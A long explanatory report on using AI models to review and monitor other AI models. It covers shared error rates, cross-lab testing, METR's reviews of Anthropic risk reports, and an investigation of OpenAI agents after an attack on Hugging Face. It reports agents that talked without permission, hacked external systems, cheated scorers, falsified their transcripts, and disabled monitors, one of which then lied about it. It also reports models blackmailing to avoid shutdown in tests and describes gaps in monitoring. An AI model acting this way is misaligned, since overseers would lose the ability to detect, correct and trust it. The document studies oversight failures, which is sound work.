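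Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard once the researchers allowed for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. According to their regression, when two models were both wrong, they would give the same answer about 13 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average than if both were average. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because accurate models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

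Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. If a judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is judging, it will mark that answer as correct. The judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, in some cases especially when those models came from the judge's own company.

More recent work has found similar patterns in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so the vote rejected an available correct answer about 14% of the time.

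*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. With a correlation of 0.59, averaging 30 answers from different models removes about as much error as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. The largest commercial models might behave differently, but Kim and colleagues' results give little reason to expect more accurate models to make more varied mistakes.

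### Does a different maker's model solve the problem?

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song tested this with the same 150 planted errors, in documents and programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. In the main comparison, one Claude review found 56 errors and one review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Combined, those two reviews found 85 errors (57%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (43%).

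The blind-spot calculation can also be done with these real figures. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of the 94 that Claude had missed. If its misses had been unrelated to Claude's, about 54 errors would have escaped both models, but 65 did. GPT-5.4 still caught 29 of the errors Claude had missed, while a second Claude review caught only eight more. Using a different company's model therefore reduced the shared blind spot but did not remove it.

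Some of the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 items that allowed the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, which is not a significant difference. Song also matched the models' reports to the planted errors automatically, without checking the matches by hand, and could not verify the original records of the Claude reviews. Other mixed pairs found as few as 45% of the errors.

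A different model can also lack the knowledge needed to review the work. All the outside models scored lower than Claude on the programs, though they scored higher on the tutorials. They sometimes reported that Claude-specific features or tools did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, scored no better overall than Claude reviewing its own work.

Which model reviews the work can matter more than whether it differs from the model that wrote it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems, then review and rewrite the solutions without running the code.

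| Who wrote the code | Correct with no review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 corrected three of Claude's solutions but broke 13 that had worked. When it reviewed its own code instead, the results improved considerably. A safety reviewer who only reported problems could not break working code this way, but their false alarms would still waste the team's time.

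Labs can also use a second model to find cases for people to examine. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using OpenAI's GPT-5 to check Claude's grading on 250 prompts in a test of political even-handedness. The graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic reviewed the differences by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes gave credit to answers that sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. This method misses cases where both graders make the same mistake, so people also need to check some cases where the graders agree.

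### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both labs relaxed some of their own models' safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests. The people who chose the tests and judged the results did not work for the company that built the models, which gave them more separation from the developer than a lab's own evaluators usually have.

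OpenAI found that Claude kept hidden instructions secret as well as OpenAI's best models or slightly better. Claude was worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements.

Anthropic used agents built on Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. It also ran 50 longer automated investigations of each model and used hand-built fictional scenarios. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or biological weapons. All the models sometimes used blackmail to avoid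 being shut down when a scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

Both labs still relied on AI to judge the results. Anthropic used Claude to summarise and score much of the output, and acknowledged that this could introduce bias. Any bias towards Claude was too weak to stop o3 from coming out ahead of Claude Opus 4, but it could have affected closer comparisons. OpenAI's automated grader made errors, and in one jailbreak test Claude performed as well as o3 once OpenAI had accounted for those errors.

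Each lab also knew less about the other's models than about its own. Some of OpenAI's prompts came from testers who had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so those prompts may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic's test software did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

The labs tested models that were already public, so the results could not affect the decision to release them. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. It thought the less conventional scenarios, including some about whistleblowing, were useful because they went beyond its usual tests. This suggests that a rival can widen the range of tests, but the exchange gives little evidence that a rival will find serious faults the developer has missed.

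OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models again in 2026, as reported in The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. They had begun work on a formal contract before abandoning the deal for unknown reasons, according to coverage summarised by Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan suggests several obstacles that might have discouraged the labs, though none is confirmed as a reason for the deal's collapse. A rival with special access would learn where a model is weak and could use the model's answers to train its own. A written warning from a rival could also become evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway.

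### What the experiments can show about a real review team

Experiments like these can show that a particular procedure is unreliable. A lab that asks agents to rate their own actions at the end of a session can repeat Khullar and colleagues' comparison with its own prompts and models, and change the procedure if the ratings shift. The experiments cannot measure what share of faults the lab's whole review team misses.

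Unlike the models in these studies, a team can run the code, compare a transcript with other logs, question an engineer or spend a week following up an odd result. It also decides what to ask. A model that rates each action for security risk might never mention that agents delete failed tests, but a person who noticed one deletion could have the model search every transcript for more. However, the experiments used short pieces of work with known faults, while real transcripts are longer and may contain problems that nobody has thought to define.

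People can find faults that a model misses by reading transcripts it has passed as harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a serious fault, and the model flags 40 of those and nothing else. The remaining 60 are among the 9,960 it passed. Someone who reads 200 of the passed transcripts at random has about a 70% chance of seeing at least one of the 60. If they read only the transcripts the model flagged, they will see none of them.

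The 70% figure depends on the reader recognising the fault. A reader who relies on the model's summary of each transcript, or its explanation of what the agent was trying to do, could miss the fault for the same reason the model did. Reading the transcript first would give the reader a better chance of noticing it.

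## Anthropic's use of Claude to evaluate Claude, and the reviews of its risk reports

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, a document describing the model and its test results. In the card, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". The model was helping to maintain its own tests, which goes further than judging finished work.

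Anthropic said that using Claude to evaluate Claude could let a misaligned model influence the systems that measure its abilities. For example, the model could change a scoring program to count some successful break-ins on a hacking test as failures, and call the change a bug fix. A model with no hidden aims could make the same change by mistake. Anthropic also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code they do not fully understand.

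Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it believed that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, because Opus 4.6 had helped to analyse the results. Anthropic said it was developing safeguards, but did not describe them in that part of the card.

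The quality of the tests mattered because one result was close. Anthropic wanted to rule out that Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, but the model's benchmark scores had roughly reached the level where benchmarks alone could no longer do so. On one automated test, the model did more than twice as well with an experimental setup as with the standard one. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, which outside reviewers later criticised.

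### Claude as grader, monitor and code reviewer

Anthropic has also used older Claude models to check newer ones. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system cards, the company used Opus 4.6 to help score mathematics olympiad proofs when testing Opus 4.6's successor, Claude Mythos Preview, and also used it as a grader and transcript reviewer. This avoids having a model grade its own answers, often too generously, but the two models come from the same developer and may share blind spots.

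By August 2026, Anthropic was using Claude models to check its work at several points. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the company's account of these checks in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 read records of what Claude did inside the company, and Opus 4.8 also reviewed proposed code changes. A Mythos model examined training environments, the simulated tasks from which a new model learns, for any that might reward the new model for seeking power.

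The monitoring works in two stages. Claude models first flag suspicious actions, and a second stage removes common false alarms and summarises the rest. Researchers then read about 50 cases a week. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the real problems the first stage had caught.

An invented example shows why a lab might accept that loss. Suppose the first stage flags 90 real problems and 18,500 harmless actions. Researchers who read 50 cases a week would need about seven years to get through them. If the second stage passes on only 40 of the real problems and 100 of the harmless actions, they can finish in about three weeks. But they will never see the other 50 real problems, and they can't work out from the cases they read how many are missing.

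The monitors also skip some activity, including any step in which a model uses no tools, and Anthropic acknowledged that a model that understood its situation well enough could predict some of the gaps. There were also simple ways to turn monitoring off. When Anthropic asked several models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, none mentioned these, which is reassuring only if the models answered honestly. A METR employee who attacked the monitors found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

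Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic would notice a serious problem in time. Models had unintended open internet access in some evaluations, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old runs after events at OpenAI.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the report's misalignment section. According to Mowshowitz, one of Claude's criticisms was that alignment tests may become less informative once a company knows what it will measure and trains its models accordingly. Still, the review is hard to treat as independent evidence about whether Claude is safe, since a misaligned model could also write a few sensible criticisms.

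### How Anthropic writes and reviews a risk report

For Opus 4.6, three teams tested the model's abilities and wrote up their findings. A separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticised their report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive received both documents and decided which safeguards the model needed.

Under the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic can release a new model between reports, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases one significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

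In a full external review, outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. By the time the reviewers finish, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will usually have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing external reviews before the board and trust do theirs.

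The policy sets conditions for these reviewers that resemble the rules for financial auditors. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. The people doing the review must not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them.

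A full external review is required only in certain circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request one at any time and to approve the reviewers.

### Three reviews by METR

Most outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its first three reviews covered two reports on sabotage and one section on automated research. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that could contribute to a later catastrophe.

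| | Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | Automated research section, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conclusion | Risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Risk from Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models is very low |
| What METR saw beyond the public text | Full report, internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one employee interview | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results |
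| METR's view | Agreed, and found the evidence strong enough overall | Agreed, but less confidently without the model's record since release | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Check for confidential information | Redaction and a general veto | Redaction and a general veto |

METR agreed with Anthropic each time, but by early 2026 it was relying more on evidence from outside the company's reports. When METR reviewed Opus 4.6, the model had been in public use for weeks or months without a major incident. Reviewers will not have that kind of evidence before a release, and they may never have it for a model that stays inside the company, such as "Model 2", which Anthropic described in August as somewhat more capable than its released Mythos 5.

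### The corrected answer in the 2025 pilot

Anthropic (2025) used a pilot report to try out the kind of argument and review it expected to need for more dangerous models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the models for writing down bad intentions.

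This assumption mattered because developers read a model's written reasoning to find out what it is planning. If training penalises a model each time it writes about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it may not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR later said its questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication on the subject.

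Anthropic's managers were therefore relying on a wrong answer to an important question, apparently in good faith. The review worked well here, but METR could check little without the company's cooperation. It planned to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to test whether their accounts matched. By the time it published, it had interviewed one and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

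When METR announced the review, it admitted that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". It had assumed good faith for many claims. A dishonest developer could have stood by the first answer about training, and a single interview would probably not have exposed the dishonesty.

Anthropic also published a review of the pilot by its own Stress Testing team, which likewise accepted the conclusion but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. It thought more time might have resolved some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. The company had already revised the report in response to earlier drafts of METR's review, which listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final review listed three significant issues and nine minor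 ones.

### Tests that a model may recognise

In 2026 METR's main objection was that Anthropic's alignment tests might miss bad behaviour. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* raised the possibility that Opus 4.6 could tell when it was being tested and behave better as a result. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, but it had not tested and checked the two models in the same way.

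Anthropic tested whether Claude would protect other copies of itself, using scenarios in which a Claude monitor might overlook another copy's bad behaviour. It saw nothing concerning, but it relied largely on Opus 4.5 to grade the results, and METR expected the models to recognise such scenarios as artificial. METR also pointed out that a message that could turn the working copies of Claude against their task might turn the monitors too. A person or a model could then deliberately create a blind spot shared by developer and reviewer.

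METR recommended using several different language models for important checks, such as the search for training environments that reward power-seeking, and having people verify the results. Experiments that paired different models as reviewers suggest that using more than one model would help, though both models would still miss many of the same errors. The checkers Mowshowitz described in August were all Claude models.

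Anthropic told METR in private correspondence that one set of sabotage experiments had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable at the task than the report indicated. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the result, but made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic revised this report too, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR published reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the original. A reader who saw only the later review would have underestimated how many problems an outside reviewer had found in a report Anthropic had already prepared for publication.

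Anthropic could have vetoed either review but did not. It only had METR reword one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it never appeared. The veto could still have encouraged METR to soften its criticism, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

### The survey of 16 employees

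METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, in AI or any other field. Its main evidence was the staff survey.

The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which would have covered estimates of both 1% and 45%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, their average estimate could have been anything from zero to just under 50%.

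The survey's wording may also have encouraged low estimates. Anthropic told staff in the introduction that it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question was in a table that asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, and rated the wording problem as minor.

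Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher estimate. Three said a replacement was likely within three months, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

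METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so an accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. But following up in this way could only lower the survey's result. Some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood the threshold, and Anthropic did not ask them to reconsider.

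The sample was small too. If 10% of the company's researchers thought the model could already do the job, a random sample of 16 would have a 19% chance of including none of them. METR also doubted that staff could judge this accurately, given its earlier experiments on how AI affects programmers' work.

METR's other main criticism, which did not depend on the survey, was that Anthropic had treated full automation as the danger, when AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction. If models ran all the experiments and analysed the results, the remaining human work might not slow progress much. Showing that a model cannot fully replace a junior researcher would therefore not rule out a dramatic speed-up.

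METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion, as did the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field. Most of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

Anthropic had also given METR an internal review of this section, but that review was not public, so outsiders cannot compare the two. METR expected the company to correct its account of the missing answer, so it again wrote one review of the original text and another that assumed the correction. It directed readers to the first.

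### What changed by August 2026

Anthropic's August report addressed some of METR's criticisms. According to Mowshowitz, it introduced a test called CoBench, in which models try to find the causes of problems Anthropic had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, and Anthropic thought a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test gives reviewers something more definite to examine than a survey with a 50% cut-off, although Anthropic chose both the problems and the 85% mark.

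METR had also advised Anthropic to monitor close to 100% of Claude Code use inside the company, up from 10%. By August, one of the monitors covered all output that included extended reasoning from the most common agent software, for most internal users. Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

METR reviewed two sections of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could again have vetoed publication, but made no redactions.

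For the section on automated research, METR had much more access, as part of a wider assessment inside Anthropic that autumn. The public report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

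In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

Under Anthropic's policy, a full external review is compulsory only if the company concludes that a model has crossed that threshold, and if the public report omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic produces the estimate itself, and an estimate of 1.97 leaves the review optional, while an estimate of 2 could make it compulsory. The trust can request a review in either case, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report.

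METR's review went ahead anyway because Anthropic had agreed to it. Readers can see that METR and Anthropic disagreed about the threshold, but they cannot fully judge who was right. METR's wider assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

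## The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI invited METR to examine an attack that OpenAI's agents had already carried out, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mostly concerned harm that had not happened. The three outside investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read, so they analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack.

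OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of agents separate tasks, many of them impossible, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate without permission and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how to cheat the program that scored their tasks. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

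### What OpenAI asked the investigators to examine

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI soon came under public pressure to explain what had happened. The company promised a technical report, and on 29 July it agreed to a separate inquiry by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

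The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, but the investigators could not pursue either activity. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack.

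The public has only OpenAI's account of how its staff missed the warning signs. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that in late May an internal team had seen agents using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the team's observations were. Rebuilding the system that held the message board also cleared it, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had programs that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests.

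OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it had used what it learned from this incident to make the monitors better at catching the same kinds of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of attack. The investigators had no mandate to check OpenAI's result.

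### Three visits and a test for missing transcripts

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they kept finding gaps in the data and OpenAI invited them back.

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | A partial account, with no way to tell how much was missing |
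| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 in total | These transcripts covered only a minority of the activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | The set covered nearly all the relevant agents, and some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what this search had missed, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the message board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set of transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

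Auditors use much the same test to check whether a list of unpaid invoices is complete. It only needs a second record of the same events. The investigators repeated the test on the final set of transcripts and identified the agent behind 99 of 100 messages. Because many transcripts had short gaps or ended early, they concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

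The larger data set changed some of the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified records, so a report based on the original two days would have missed this. OpenAI deserves some credit for supplying the extra data, because the investigators had offered after the first visit to publish with the data they had, as long as they could describe its limits.

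The investigators still had to take some things on trust. They saw only one transcript from the period between 26 June and 6 July, and OpenAI attested that nothing important was missing from that period and that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and withdrawn it from everyone, including its own researchers. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from changing an agent's instructions to see whether it would still take part in the attack.

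METR does not accept payment for assessments like this one, so the investigators had no fee to lose, unlike Enron's auditors. They did accept free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000, or about $22,000 per investigator per day on site. This was far more than the median OpenAI researcher was using in August. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit at their request, eventually to ten times the original. They could not have analysed so much data in six days without this help, so the company under investigation controlled how much they could examine.

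### GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst

The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. They had the model search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including deceiving people, tampering with records and trying to warn a human. For each search, the model listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions.

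The investigators themselves read many messages and some passages from the transcripts, but GPT-5.6 Sol had usually picked out the passages. They tried to check its work, but short extracts made little sense without context. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read all of it properly.

The investigators caught a number of errors. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. The first search for deception missed the falsified records, and a later search designed to find them still missed some, including those of the agent that had started the main message board. The investigators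 expected that they had missed other errors.

Wijk and colleagues also noticed that the model tended to accept an agent's view of events when it read that agent's transcript. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The model's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators then asked a second GPT-5.6 Sol agent to review the case. It suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the change had been approved by other agents, which were also taking part in the attack.

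Khullar and colleagues measured similar leniency when a model rated its own actions, but GPT-5.6 Sol was too generous even towards other agents, most of which ran on a different OpenAI model. The investigators did not measure how often it was too generous, so nobody can correct their findings for this.

Some findings depend more than others on the model's judgement. The figure of about 1,200 agents comes largely from a text search for transcripts that mentioned the message board, while the figure of about 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification. The investigators also checked their estimates of when each action took place against the true times of 20 actions, which OpenAI gave them. The estimates in that sample were accurate to within a few minutes.

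The investigators had no similar way to check one of the most reassuring findings, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but a model biased in the agents' favour could easily have missed or excused such cases. The investigators warned that the model's summaries might make the agents' deceptive behaviour look better than it was. They could have estimated roughly how many cases the model missed by planting invented ones in the transcripts.

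GPT-5.6 Sol might also have misled the investigators on purpose. It had worked with other agents on activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that activity might have made it more likely to side with those agents. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. They wrote that they could not rule out that some of its analysis contained lies or was deliberately misleading.

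A reader of OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents* had already asked why the company was using one of its latest models to watch its own agents, since a scheming model might decide not to report them. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* made the same objection to the inquiry, writing that the method might be fine for now but "would fail catastrophically" if models were scheming together.

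The investigators defended their use of AI by saying the work would have been "completely infeasible" without it in the time they had. A rough calculation supports this. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, the whole set would contain 2.6 billion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 160,000 tokens a day and need 65 working years to finish.

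That explains why they needed a model, but not why they needed GPT-5.6 Sol. Their report does not say whether OpenAI would have let them use another company's model. OpenAI might have objected to sending a competitor the private reasoning of an unreleased model, but it could have run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. In Song's experiment with planted errors, a second company's model caught some errors that the first company's model had missed. A different model might have been worse at analyzing hacking, but it would have been useful for checking a sample of the passages that GPT-5.6 Sol had classified as harmless.

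The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the model's mistakes. Changing their prompts improved the results somewhat, but they remained less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people could investigate by hand.

### Records that agents can alter

Even a better analyst would have had to work from records the agents had tampered with. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained commands or results that an agent had deliberately falsified. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and penalise them for cheating. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they were trying to fool this scorer rather than people, but the falsified records could mislead anyone who relied on them.

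All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but acknowledged that sufficiently successful tampering might not be visible in a transcript at all. They argued that agents would probably have gone through intermediate stages before they could falsify records without leaving a trace, and that some of those attempts would have shown up. This argument is reasonable for the period up to 13 July, but agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems over the following week, and the investigators had no transcripts from that week.

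The copy of the message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the messages. The investigators had seen agents try and fail to delete or edit messages. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy, but they could not rule it out.

A reviewer normally checks what an agent says it did against a log. If the agent can edit the log, the two accounts are no longer independent, and their agreement proves very little. More reading does not solve this problem, because every reviewer who reads the same false entry will reach the same wrong conclusion. A clean log is also less reassuring, since it might mean that nothing happened or that an agent removed the evidence.

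Reviewers can detect a false transcript by comparing it with a record that the agent could not reach. Suppose a transcript shows an agent listing the files in a folder at 2:05 pm, but a separate network log shows it sending a large file to another company at that moment. The transcript would look normal without the log. JPMorgan's trading partners provided this kind of check when they disputed its prices. In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face had its own records. It reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, which matched the transcripts.

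### Agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring

After the attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to many more training runs and tests. In October 2026 it disclosed that agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened some of that monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both main cases were discovered early that month, and in each the agent had treated a routine instruction as permission to make the change.

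In the first case, an agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team. The monitor kept recording problems, but no person received a warning. In the second case, an agent removed a monitor from a program it was moving, then falsely told the user that it had not. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reported that the agent had also changed an automated test so that the program would pass only without the monitor. A reviewer who relied on that test would have had no reason to look further.

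OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, which would have alerted its security team immediately, and its systems did not stop either agent automatically. The company had also seen several cases in which a monitored agent started other, unmonitored work. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for this behaviour. It said the agents might simply have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, and it planned to test whether its models had a specific tendency to avoid monitoring.

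For a reviewer, the missing alerts matter more than the cause, because an agent that turns off a monitor after misunderstanding an instruction leaves the same gap as one that does so to hide something. OpenAI has instructed the AI reviewer that checks its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a written argument that the monitoring is adequate for each category of work, and to shut down work that doesn't meet this requirement. The AI reviewer was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, so the new instructions will need testing.

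### OpenAI's control over the report

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their agreement, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public, which included nearly all their findings. Their private report to OpenAI included more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but the company allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

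The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't see the redacted material, but they would at least know if the investigators thought a redaction had hidden something important.

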